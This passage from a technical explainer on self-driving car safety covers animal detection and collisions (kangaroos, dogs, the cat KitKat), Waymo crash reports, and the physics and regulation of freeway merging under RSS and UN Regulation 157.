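Volvo's S90 and XC90 models had a system for detecting deer, elk and caribou, but in 2017 the company found that it did not work properly with kangaroos, according to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*. David Pickett, Volvo's technical manager in Australia, said that a kangaroo in mid-hop looked further away than it was, then closer when it landed.

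The system used the ground as its reference for distance, as Matthews (2017) explains. A camera at height h can estimate the distance to an animal from the angle at which it sees the animal's feet, provided the feet are on the road. If they are at height j above it, an animal at distance d appears to be at

d′ = d × h/(h − j)

To a camera 1.5 m above the road, a kangaroo 30 m away and half a metre in the air appears to be 45 m away. When it lands, the estimate drops back to 30 m. The animal then seems to have moved 15 m towards the car in a fraction of a second, and the tracking software may discard it as an error.

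A lidar would avoid this mistake because it measures distance directly. Radar also measures distance directly, and Volvo's system used it too, according to *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*, but the software still has to match the radar echo to the animal in the image. Pickett also mentioned that a kangaroo has a different outline when it sits, stands and hops, which better distance measurement does not solve.

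News reports treated the trouble with kangaroos as a problem for self-driving cars, although the feature was meant to assist human drivers. Pickett said the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia. *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, in Volvo Cars' current manual, lists animals in general among the obstacles the company's cars can identify, and warns that several limiting conditions can combine to cause an incorrect response. It does not show how well the cars now track a hopping kangaroo.

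Kangaroos are involved in 80% of Australia's collisions with animals, according to a motoring association cited by the BBC. A developer could therefore have excellent results with deer and still know almost nothing about how its cars handle the main animal hazard in a new country. The definition of the operational design domain should list local animals, and the tests have to include them.

### A dog from between parked cars

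On a city street the car is slower, but it may have almost no warning. Suppose a dog runs out 8 m ahead, the brakes act after 0.3 seconds, and the car then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If v is the car's speed, t the delay, a the deceleration and D the distance to the dog, the impact speed is

√(v² − 2a(D − vt))

At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the car travels 3.4 m before the brakes act. In the remaining 4.6 m it slows to 7.1 m/s, so it hits the dog at about 16 mph. At 20 mph, it travels 2.7 m during the delay and needs another 5 m to stop, so it stops about 30 cm short of the dog.

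| Speed when the dog appears | Impact speed | Kinetic energy left at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | The car stops | None |
| 22 mph | 9 mph | 16% |
| 25 mph | 16 mph | 40% |
| 30 mph | 24 mph | 65% |

Lowering the car's speed helps more than a faster computer. If the delay at 25 mph falls from 0.3 to 0.2 seconds, the car still hits the dog at 13 mph. It would stop in time only if there were almost no delay. Slowing to 20 mph in advance also lets the car stop in time, and adds about two seconds to the trip for every 100 m of parked cars.

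To slow down before an animal appears, the car has to respond to places it cannot see into. Its perception software must mark the gaps between parked vehicles as hidden, not empty, and its planner must allow for an animal or a child coming out of them. The car can also drive further from the parked vehicles, which lets its sensors see deeper into each gap.

Once the dog is visible, whether the car hits it depends partly on what the dog does next. A car braking from 25 mph reaches the dog's path after 0.8 seconds. A dog running at 5 m/s has covered 4 m by then and may be clear of the car, but one that freezes in the lane will be hit. Braking gives the dog more time to get out of the way. Steering slightly to one side within the lane can also help, but only if the planner correctly predicts which way the dog will move.

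*Report 30270-15403* (2026), a copy of a Waymo crash report to NHTSA on the tracking website Platform Aeronaut, describes a collision with a dog in San Francisco in June 2026. The dog entered the street from the right between two parked cars. The Waymo slowed and steered left, the way the dog was running, and the dog hit the front right side of the car. The listed speed was 16 mph. The report does not include how far away the dog was when it appeared, so readers cannot tell from it whether braking in a straight line would have been better.

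Detecting an animal does not always prevent a collision. When a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023, its software had detected the dog but the human test driver had not, according to CarExpert.

Braking for an animal can also injure people. In Phoenix in December 2025, a Waymo slowed for a dog and began to move into the next lane, and the car behind ran into it. The Waymo's passenger was taken to hospital with minor injuries, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13372* (2025). The earlier rule for debris, which weighs the harm from an impact against the harm from braking, also applies to animals. But when a car hits a squirrel or a cat, nearly all the harm falls on the animal. Measurement can't settle how much that harm should count against the risk to a motorcyclist behind the car, so the developer has to decide.

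### KitKat and the space under a stopped car

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo ran over and killed a cat named KitKat outside Randa's Market in San Francisco, where he lived. Three days later, Waymo confirmed the collision and said that the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away" (Mission Local, 2025). In December, Mission Local reported that surveillance video contradicted this account.

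The crash report Waymo submitted to NHTSA in November also describes a different sequence. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12070* (2025), the car was stopped at the kerb while passengers got in. The cat walked from the sidewalk and sat partly under the car's front right corner. A pedestrian crouched beside the car and reached for the cat, which moved further underneath. The pedestrian stepped back onto the sidewalk, the car drove off, and its rear right tyre hit the cat at 5 mph.

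The car was already stopped and could have stayed there, so reaction time and braking distance did not matter. The report leaves out whether the software ever detected the cat, which is the most important fact.

The car's sensors may have had difficulty detecting it. Suppose the example lidar from earlier, 2.18 m above the road, sits in the middle of a roof whose edges are 1.6 m high and 0.8 m to each side. The roof hides the road for about 2.2 m beyond its edge. Sensors lower on the body can cover that strip, but little of the space beneath the car, which is only about 15 cm high.

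The software must therefore remember when an animal or a child goes under the car, and treat it as still there until it comes out. A similar memory would have helped in the collision described in the previous section, in which passing vehicles hid a police officer from a Waymo. A person crouching next to a wheel is also a reason to wait, even if the car has detected nothing underneath.

Waiting can cause long delays, because a cat may settle under a warm car for an hour. The car could sound a warning, then prompt its passengers or remote staff to check. Engineers can test all this cheaply by pulling a dummy under the car on a string. The car passes only if its wheels stay still until the dummy is out again. Repeating the test without a dummy shows how often the car waits when nothing is there.

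In response to the death, Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, called for a law that would let counties vote on whether to ban self-driving vehicles, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### What the crash reports contain

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but the agency has not published a count of those involving animals. The closest figure is in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026). The agency's analysts classified 1,437 crashes of light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, and put 21 of them in a category for cars that hit a pedestrian or an animal head-on. The analysis does not count pedestrians and animals separately, and a crash in which a rear tyre ran over a cat would probably fall into another category.

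The individual reports are more informative. The next table groups 17 animal collisions involving Waymo cars from April 2022 to June 2026, based on the copies of the reports on Platform Aeronaut's website. The last column lists the report numbers. "Pet" means an animal that Waymo calls domestic without naming the species.

| How the animal came into the car's path | Collisions | Animals | Reported speed | Reports |
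|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran onto a highway or other fast road | 3 | 1 deer, 2 raccoons | 48–61 mph | 30270-15249, 30270-13663, 30531-7966 |
| Entered a street, no parked car mentioned | 6 | 3 cats, 2 dogs, 1 pet | 0–35 mph | 30270-15002, 30270-10695, 30270-8120, 30270-5762, 30270-3841, 30270-3010 |
| Came out from between or in front of parked or queuing vehicles | 4 | 1 dog, 3 pets | 16–21 mph | 30270-15403, 30270-11698, 30270-10957, 30270-9822 |
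| Was lying in the lane | 2 | 2 dogs | 30–31 mph | 30270-9569, 30270-9177 |
| Was under the stopped car | 1 | 1 cat | 5 mph | 30270-12070 |
| Path not stated | 1 | 1 pet | 20 mph | 30270-13270 |

The table is only a sample. The Daily Mail found at least nine Waymo crashes with animals in NHTSA's data for July 2025 to July 2026, according to a reprint of its article, *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026). The table has only seven from those months. A crash can also be counted twice, because two companies can report it. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30531-5770* is a second account, filed by the contractor Transdev, of the dog's death in May 2023.

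In the four cases with a hidden animal, the cars were going 16 to 21 mph, close to the highest speed at which the car in the worked example can stop in time, so the animals probably appeared closer than 8 m or the cars reacted late. The reports do not include the distances needed to tell which.

The two cases in which a dog was lying in the lane are more worrying. The car didn't have to predict the dog's movement, and at 30 mph on a dry road it would need only about 22 m to stop, even with the half-second delay and moderate braking assumed earlier. In one case, another vehicle had apparently just hit the dog and may have blocked the Waymo's view. In the other, in Phoenix at night, Waymo described nothing that hid the dog. The car may have failed to detect it, or classified it as something it could drive over.

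None of the 17 reports lists an injury, but two cars needed a tow truck after collisions with a deer in Burlingame and a raccoon on a Texas freeway. The Phoenix crash in which a passenger went to hospital is not in the table because the car avoided the dog. The SGO data list it as a crash with a passenger car, so a search for animals will miss it.

### No human benchmark

Nobody knows whether human drivers would have hit fewer animals on the same streets. Such comparisons usually rely on police data, but most US states' crash databases do not record whether an animal was involved, according to *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026). That study uses 4.9 million crash records from Colorado, Utah, Iowa and Illinois to train software to recognise unlabelled animal crashes from other details in the record. The method may improve counts of deer collisions,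 but it cannot recover crashes that nobody reported.

Most collisions with pets are probably never reported to the police. A driver who runs over a cat at night may not notice and would rarely call the police, whereas Waymo reported a collision with a cat at 5 mph. The AAA Foundation's national estimate is therefore not a valid benchmark for a robotaxi in a city, especially since it consists largely of crashes on rural and faster roads.

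A usable benchmark would require cameras on human-driven cars that travel the same streets at the same hours as robotaxis, and reviewers to log every contact with an animal in the recordings. Current evidence doesn't show whether robotaxis kill more or fewer pets than human drivers do.

### Tesla's grey kittens

On 3 October 2026, Tesla extended the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk wrote that the main remaining task at night was avoiding pets that are hard to see, "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). He added that cameras see very well in the dark when the AI counts photons. *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (OKdiario, 2026) notes that Musk gave no figures and did not say whether the closing time depended on this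 work.

Within ten days, Musk publicly attacked Tesla's rival Waymo. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026), a Daily Mail article, reported his remark on 12 October, along with his promise of an update for detecting animals at night. According to the article, Musk said Tesla had solved the problem, but he gave no data and no date for the update. On 21 November, Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD to early users. The release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), list improved detection of small animals. Tesla also claims in the notes a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but that figure covers all kinds of situation, and the notes include no separate figure for animals.

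Counting photons can help, within limits. Suppose the image of a kitten collects N photons, and an equal area of road differs from it in brightness by a fraction c. The difference is cN photons, while random variation in the count is about √N. For the difference to be five times the random variation, the camera needs

N = 25/c²

That is 10,000 photons for a difference of 5% and 250,000 for a difference of 1%. Good software can approach this limit but cannot beat it. Extra light also makes cracks and tar seams clearer, so the software still has to distinguish a kitten from a seam. The kitten's visible colour hardly matters for a lidar, because the animal stands above the road surface, but Waymo's cars have hit cats even though they have lidar.

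Tesla reported one animal collision to NHTSA between July 2025 and July 2026, involving a robotaxi with a human supervisor. The Daily Mail warns against comparing this with Waymo's nine, because Tesla's fleet was smaller and operated mostly in Austin. Tesla's Austin service is also closed between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., when nine of the 17 Waymo collisions in the table happened. To support Musk's claim, Tesla could publish a track test with dummy cats of several colours on dark asphalt, including the detection distance and number of false alarms for each.

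### Whether animals are road users

In May 2026, regulators discussed whether animals should count as road users. A United Nations working party on automated vehicles, known as GRVA, was finishing a new regulation on automated driving systems. Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in paragraph 2.21.

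The experts replied that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving. A table in its Annex 5 lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Some experts said the definition was critical and questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects, for example. The group put off the proposal until a meeting in Brussels in July. The text that GRVA adopted and sent to a vote in June therefore includes animals in the annex but not in the definition.

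The difference could matter in practice because a definition applies wherever the regulation uses the term, while a table entry applies only where the table does. But a definition that covered every animal equally could lead developers to make cars brake hard for a squirrel even with a motorcyclist close behind. A minimum size would easily answer the objection about insects, but it would not settle how much risk to people is acceptable to protect an animal.

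Two further proposals would change the guidance document that accompanies the regulation. One would add animals to the examples of what a car may meet in driving situations and test scenarios, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The other, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would add animals and children, including those "under the vehicle carriage", to the examples of safety-relevant objects. That wording would cover KitKat's case directly and give developers something specific to test without changing the definition. GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance document on the agenda for the experts' next session, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

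## Merging into moving traffic

On a freeway on-ramp, the driver behind watches the merging car and responds to it, so the car's own behaviour changes the traffic it has to predict. This makes merging different from avoiding an animal, which runs into the road whatever the car is about to do.

### From the ramp to the lane

A car might come out of a ramp's curve at 15 m/s (34 mph) while traffic in the nearest lane moves at 30 m/s (67 mph). The car first has to find a gap. Accelerating at 2 m/s² to 25 m/s (56 mph) takes five seconds, in which the car covers 100 m and the traffic 150 m. The gap it will enter is therefore about 50 m behind it when it starts to accelerate, perhaps where a barrier blocks the sensors' view.

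The car then has to predict whether the driver at the back of that gap will hold speed, slow down, change lanes or speed up. The early signs are slight, because a driver who slows at 0.5 m/s² is only 1 m/s slower after two seconds. Radar's speed readings are more useful here than for stationary debris.

The car then signals, and the driver's response gives the planner better evidence. Matching the speed of the traffic also helps, because a gap between cars moving at the same speed does not shrink.

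Finally, the car has to either merge or stop before the ramp ends. Moving 3.5 m sideways takes about 3.7 seconds if the sideways acceleration stays within 1 m/s², and at 25 m/s the car travels 94 m in that time. Stopping from the same speed on a wet road takes 91 m under the earlier assumptions. If the car has started neither maneuver with less than about 90 m of ramp left, it can't merge smoothly or stop without braking harder than assumed.

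Stopping also makes the next attempt harder. A car accelerating from a standstill at 2.5 m/s² needs ten seconds and 125 m to reach 25 m/s. In that time a car in the lane covers 300 m, so the merging car would need a gap of more than 175 m behind it, which is rare in busy traffic. A good planner therefore slows the car slightly early on and takes a later gap, to avoid having to stop at the end.

### Four kinds of merge planner

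The simplest planner follows a gap-acceptance rule. It merges if the spaces ahead and behind exceed thresholds that depend on the cars' speeds. Testers can check the rule easily by placing cars just inside and just outside the thresholds. But it usually assumes that other drivers will hold their speed, and in dense traffic no gap is long enough until somebody yields.

Game-theoretic planning treats the merge as a game in which each driver's best choice depends on the other's. In an invented example, a driver who yields loses 1 point and a car that waits loses 2. If the car merges and the driver does not yield, both lose 100. The driver does best to yield if they expect the car to merge, and to keep going if they expect it to wait. Both outcomes are stable, so the theory alone doesn't determine who goes first. The planner has to estimate the probability q that the driver will yield, and merging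 is better only if (1 − q) × 100 < 2, or q > 98%. An early signal can raise q. But the point values are guesses, and a driver looking at a phone does not choose the way the game assumes.

Learned joint prediction uses a network trained on recorded traffic to predict the paths of all nearby vehicles together, so that it does not put two of them in the same space at once. In some newer planners, the prediction also depends on the self-driving car's own planned path. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) combines such predictions with a planner that samples many possible manoeuvres and gives the most weight to those that score best.

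These predictions can reflect correlation rather than influence. Suppose recordings contain 100 cases in which a human driver on a ramp could have merged. In 40 of them, the driver behind was already slowing down, and the human merged in 38. In the other 60, the driver behind held speed, and the human merged in only two. The driver behind was already slowing in 38 of the 40 merges, so a network may learn that drivers yield 95% of the time when a car merges. If the self-driving car then merged at every opportunity, only 40% of drivers would already be slowing down, and it would have to rely on the other 60% to brake.

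An end-to-end policy can learn by imitating recorded drivers, but few recorded merges go wrong, so it gets little practice in recovering from mistakes. Reinforcement learning lets the policy practise in simulation and rewards it for success. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026), the merging policy earns a reward when the car gets from the ramp into the main lane. The ramp test uses the same traffic density and the same three simulated driving styles as the training, so success in it is weak evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar drivers. This is one reason to test the policy in deliberately hostile traffic as well, which the paper does. The standard test has 100 runs per condition. Even if all 100 merges were free of crashes, the true crash rate could still be almost 3% at 95% confidence.

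A gap-acceptance rule is much easier to verify than the other three methods, but it is the least able to negotiate with other drivers. In a sensible design, a learned planner proposes a gap and an explicit rule rejects it if it is too short.

### Why recorded traffic is not enough

Researchers have recorded a lot of motorway traffic from drones. The figures for highD and exiD in this table come from *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), and those for the other two from *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

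| Data set | Contents | Value for merging |
|---|---|---|
| highD | 16.5 hours from six straight stretches of German motorway, about 110,500 vehicles | No ramps, so only ordinary lane changes |
| exiD | 16 hours from seven German interchanges, about 69,172 vehicles | Entries and exits, in stretches of about 420 m |
| INTERACTION | Recordings from several countries | Merges, roundabouts and intersections, including hostile and cooperative driving |
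| nuPlan | 1,282 hours of driving in four cities | Simulated traffic that can react to the car |

The highD dataset records traffic from above, so no vehicle hides another, and its positions are accurate to less than 10 cm. This is ideal for studying drivers, but it gives a planner more complete and accurate data than the car's own sensors would. The recordings also cover only a 420 m stretch of road, which a vehicle at 30 m/s crosses in 14 seconds, so the driver may have begun to respond to other traffic before coming into view.

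Good results on the highD dataset do not show that software can handle ramps. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) describes the exiD dataset as more complex than highD, partly because lane numbers near a ramp may not run in order. Software that infers the direction of a lane change from those numbers alone can get it wrong. *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026) lists forced merging at congested ramps among the situations that are still sparse in driving data, because most recorded driving is routine.

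The main problem with replaying recorded traffic is that recorded drivers cannot react, and more recordings would not solve it. Suppose a human merged in front of a van and the van's driver braked. If the car under test waits during the replay, the van still brakes and opens a gap that its driver would not have opened. If the car then takes that gap, an unsafe decision looks safe. If the car instead merges two seconds earlier than the human did, the van may drive straight through it, and the test counts a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Because a replay can make the car look either safer or less safe than it is, a tester can't correct the errors with a safety margin.

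Closed-loop simulation needs simulated drivers who respond. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates how a driver accelerates or brakes behind the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], with s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the driver's preferred speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and Δv the closing speed. The driver's preferred distance s* depends on a standstill distance s₀, a time gap T, the normal acceleration a and the comfortable braking b.

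A standard IDM driver responds only to the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so it ignores a car signalling on the ramp. Once that car crosses the line, the response can be far too strong. For example, a simulated driver might be travelling at 30 m/s, with v₀ = 33 m/s, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1.5 s, a = 1.5 m/s² and b = 2 m/s². If a car enters 30 m ahead at 25 m/s, the formula gives braking of 13 m/s², which is more than tyres can normally deliver. A real driver who took a second to react could avoid contact by braking at 0.5 m/s². The formula also has no reaction time, so unless engineers limit the braking, simulated drivers can avoid crashes that no real driver could.

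According to *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025), researchers use IDM-type models to study cooperative merging without a rigorous basis in driver behaviour. Holley and colleagues proposed a "merge reactive" version in 2023, but any such model still needs checking against real drivers.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a simulator that accurately predicts one planner's crash rate may not do so for the next. If the new planner occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not reproduce their confusion, because the old planner never caused it.

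### Deriving the RSS distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors at the driving-technology company Mobileye propose a safety rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which does not require predicting what each driver will do. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. Its common-sense rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and treating right of way as something that others give.

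The basic formula gives a minimum distance between two cars in one lane. The front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes with deceleration b_max, the maximum assumed in RSS. The rear car, at speed v_r, takes a time ρ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate a until then. It then brakes with a deceleration of at least b_min, which is less than b_max.

- During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
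- It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) to stop, by the braking formula used earlier for detection distance.
- The front car stops within v_f²/(2b_max).

Because the front car brakes harder, it stays slower than the rear car once their speeds have been equal, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are stationary. The rear car avoids a collision if the starting distance is greater than its own travel minus the front car's:

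d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

In a merge, the car from the ramp becomes the front car. Suppose it enters at 25 m/s ahead of a car at 30 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 1 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 30.5 m before it brakes and 120.1 m while braking, and the front car travels 39.1 m while braking. The required gap is 30.5 + 120.1 − 39.1, or about 112 m, which the rear car would cover in 3.7 seconds at 30 m/s.

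| Change to the example | Required gap behind the merging car |
|---|---|
| None | 112 m |
| The car merges at 30 m/s | 94 m |
| The rear driver responds after 2 s | 151 m |
| The rear car brakes with at least 6 m/s² | 72 m |
| The front car brakes with at most 6 m/s² | 99 m |
| Both braking values are 6 m/s² | 59 m |

The merging car also has to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, the merging car needs another 54 m under the same assumptions, so the whole gap must be about 170 m long. In a lane that carries 1,500 cars an hour at 30 m/s, the average spacing is 72 m. If the cars arrive at random, only about 9% of the gaps are long enough, and a car on a ramp can reach only a few gaps before the ramp ends.

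Human drivers accept much less. A busy freeway lane can carry about 2,000 cars an hour, or one every 1.8 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car merging into the middle of an average gap has about 22 m in front of it and 22 m behind. This is an estimate from traffic flow. Recordings such as exiD contain the vehicle positions needed to measure accepted gaps directly.

### Is RSS too cautious?

The obvious objection is that a car that requires 112 m will often be stuck on the ramp. RSS also draws a sharp line between safe and dangerous distances and requires braking only once the car crosses it, whereas a defensive driver eases off sooner. The guarantee depends on assumed parameters, because the merging car can measure speeds but not how quickly the driver behind will respond or how well that driver's brakes work. If the real values are worse than the assumed ones, the guarantee no longer holds.

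Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a driver cannot know how hard the car ahead can brake, and that assuming unlimited braking would mean treating every car ahead as if it stood still. They propose that regulators set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads and for automated cars. They also consider it over-cautious to merge only where nobody else has to adjust. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly interprets RSS as allowing assertive but not aggressive driving.

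Defenders of RSS can also cite *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formalises the model in a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, and proves that cars following the model along a lane do not collide. The method extends the proof to program code and adds monitors that check whether simulated cars stay within the model. A developer could monitor real traffic in the same way and count how often drivers respond later or brake harder than RSS assumes.

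The proof shows that the reasoning is sound, but the assumed values may still be wrong. Better technology in the merging car shortens only the gap it needs in front. If an automated car responds in half a second and can brake at 6 m/s², that gap falls from 54 to 11 m. The gap behind stays at 112 m because it depends on a human driver's reactions. With those values, the RSS distances are more useful as gaps to restore after a merge than as a condition for starting one in dense traffic.

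### The rules in UN Regulation 157

UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, has a less demanding rule in Regulation 157. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorways at up to 130 km/h, and US robotaxis don't need approval under it. Under Amendment 4, a system may not start a lane change that makes an approaching driver brake unreasonably. For regular lane changes, the limit is 3 m/s² unless traffic rules are more specific. The two cars must also stay at least as far apart as the merging car travels in one second. If v is the merging car's speed, Δv the closing speed and B the time before the other driver brakes, the gap must be at least

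ΔvB + Δv²/(2 × 3) + v × 1 s

B is 0.4 seconds if the system detected the approaching vehicle's full width for at least a second while the merging car was moving sideways before the lane change proper, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. For the merge at 25 m/s ahead of a car at 30 m/s, these values give distances of 31 and 36 m, less than a third of the RSS distance. The UN distance is shorter mainly because the rule lets the merging car assume it will not have to brake hard. Other clauses limit its braking during the lane change to 2 m/s² and, if the driver behind has too little room, forbid it to brake harder than that for two seconds afterwards. Both limits have exceptions for emergencies, which the RSS distance takes into account.

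If the system detects no vehicle behind, it must assume that one is approaching just beyond its rear detection range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, a car merging at 90 km/h therefore needs a rear detection range of about 96 m. The system must signal throughout the lane change, and it may abandon the change and steer back if traffic allows.

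The regulation's cut-in rule reverses the roles, with the automated car behind and another vehicle moving in front of it. If the other vehicle is slower and holds its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > Δv/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Time to collision is the distance between the vehicles divided by the closing speed, Δv. Under the regulation, it is measured when the intruding vehicle's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by Δv gives the stopping-distance formula, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the automated car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle enters more than about 4 m ahead. At 20 m/s, the limit is about 40 m.

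| Standard for a merge at 25 m/s ahead of a car at 30 m/s | Gap behind | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| RSS with the example values | 112 m | The merging car brakes hard and the rear car responds poorly |
| UN lane-change rule | 31–36 m | The merging car holds its speed and the rear driver brakes at no more than 3 m/s² |
| UN cut-in rule | 4 m | The merging car holds its speed and an automated rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |

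For other critical situations, UNECE's benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, and an annex offers two models of that driver as guidance. In the first, the driver brakes only after recognising danger. The driver notices a cut-in when the other vehicle is more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then increases deceleration to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

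The second model calculates a safe distance much as RSS does, using comfortable braking of 4 m/s², and a shorter unsafe distance using 6 m/s². Between the two, it brakes in proportion to the risk, reaching about 2 m/s² at the halfway point. Because it starts braking before the distance becomes unsafe, it addresses the objection that RSS reacts only once a limit has been crossed.

The regulation classes a cut-in as unpreventable if the model driver would crash, although UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of these crashes. The two driver models can classify the same cut-in differently because one brakes earlier and the other brakes harder, so a manufacturer should publish results for both.

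### What a merge test should measure

A car that never leaves the ramp will never collide while merging, so a test has to measure success as well as safety. A useful set of measures includes the following:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Every crash the merge contributes to, including crashes between other vehicles |
| Time to collision | The lowest value during the run, for the vehicles ahead and behind |
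| Forced braking | The hardest braking by the driver behind, compared with the same run without the merging car |
| Failed merges | The share of attempts in which the car reaches the end of the ramp without a place in the lane |
| Needless stops | Stops on the ramp although the car could have reached an acceptable gap |

Time to collision can be misleading on its own. Two cars 3 m apart at equal speeds have an infinite time to collision, even though the driver behind could not react in time if the front car braked. Testers should therefore also record the time gap, which is the distance between the cars divided by the rear car's speed. At 25 m/s, a distance of 3 m is a time gap of 0.12 seconds.

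On a test track, a robot-controlled target vehicle can yield in some runs, hold its speed in others, and close the gap in the rest. The team should not give the planner advance information about which behavior the target will follow. It should report results for each behavior separately, as it does for each kind of weather in sensor tests. A hypothetical requirement might be that the car causes no collisions and no forced braking above 3 m/s², and completes 98% of the merges for which an acceptable gap exists. As in the detection tests, showing that the collision rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a collision for each behavior.

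### A year of driverless freeway rides

On 12 November 2025, Waymo became the first company in the United States to offer driverless robotaxi rides on freeways, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The service began in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles and later included Miami and Austin. It ran for roughly ten months, excluding the summer pause described earlier, before Waymo stopped it in November 2026.

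The most serious crash at a ramp happened in October 2025, before the public launch. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 m past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles entered the freeway and drove around it. An SUV tried to do the same but hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers reported back pain. The Waymo hit nothing, so a test that counted only its own collisions would have rated its behaviour as safe.

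In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a failed merge in May 2026. He filmed his Waymo trying to merge with other traffic where construction narrowed the freeway. He said that the car then accelerated down the closed lane for about 20 seconds, at around 70 mph, and that nobody from Waymo spoke to the passengers until the car had left the freeway and stopped. It is unclear from this one passenger's account whether the software failed to find a gap or never recognised that the lane was closed. In either case, accelerating down the closed lane was more dangerous than waiting.

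On 6 November, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 so officers could clear debris, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it stayed behind them. The planner may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the incident contributed to California's freeway ban.

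Excessive caution also appears in the crash record. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and the Waymo was moving in 13 of those. The review found that other drivers caused most of the 78 crashes and that Waymo's own mistakes were nearly always excessive caution. Most of the crashes did not happen during merges, but a car that hesitates on a ramp could also be hit from behind.

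None of these sources gives a failure rate for merging. Crash reports omit merges that make another driver brake hard but cause no collision, and recall filings list only events related to the defect. The conditions for lifting California's ban, as Potter describes them, cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but do not mention merging. Waymo could fill this gap by publishing how many merges its cars attempt, abandon and complete, and how much braking they force on other drivers.

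Driverless trucks will need similar evidence. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, plans to add 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026 and have 30,000 on US highways by 2030. A loaded truck that accelerates at 0.4 m/s² needs 500 m to go from 15 to 25 m/s, more than many ramps provide. Such a truck will often have to merge well below the speed of the traffic, so it will depend even more on other drivers to make room. UNECE's Amendment 4 limits regular automated lane changes to cars and light vans.

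## Collecting data on rare events

Crash reports and recalls cover only a small part of what happens to a fleet. The cars' recordings also contain near misses and objects the cars avoided, but nearly all the recorded driving is routine. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said at the CES trade show in 2026 that less than 1% of the driving data from its fleet is helpful, according to Tech Brew. A developer has to find the useful seconds, train the software on them, and check that the new version is better.

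### From one event to a new release

Suppose a robotaxi comes across a rolled-up carpet in its lane at night. The lidar gets a few points from it, the camera network labels it as road, and the car brakes hard.

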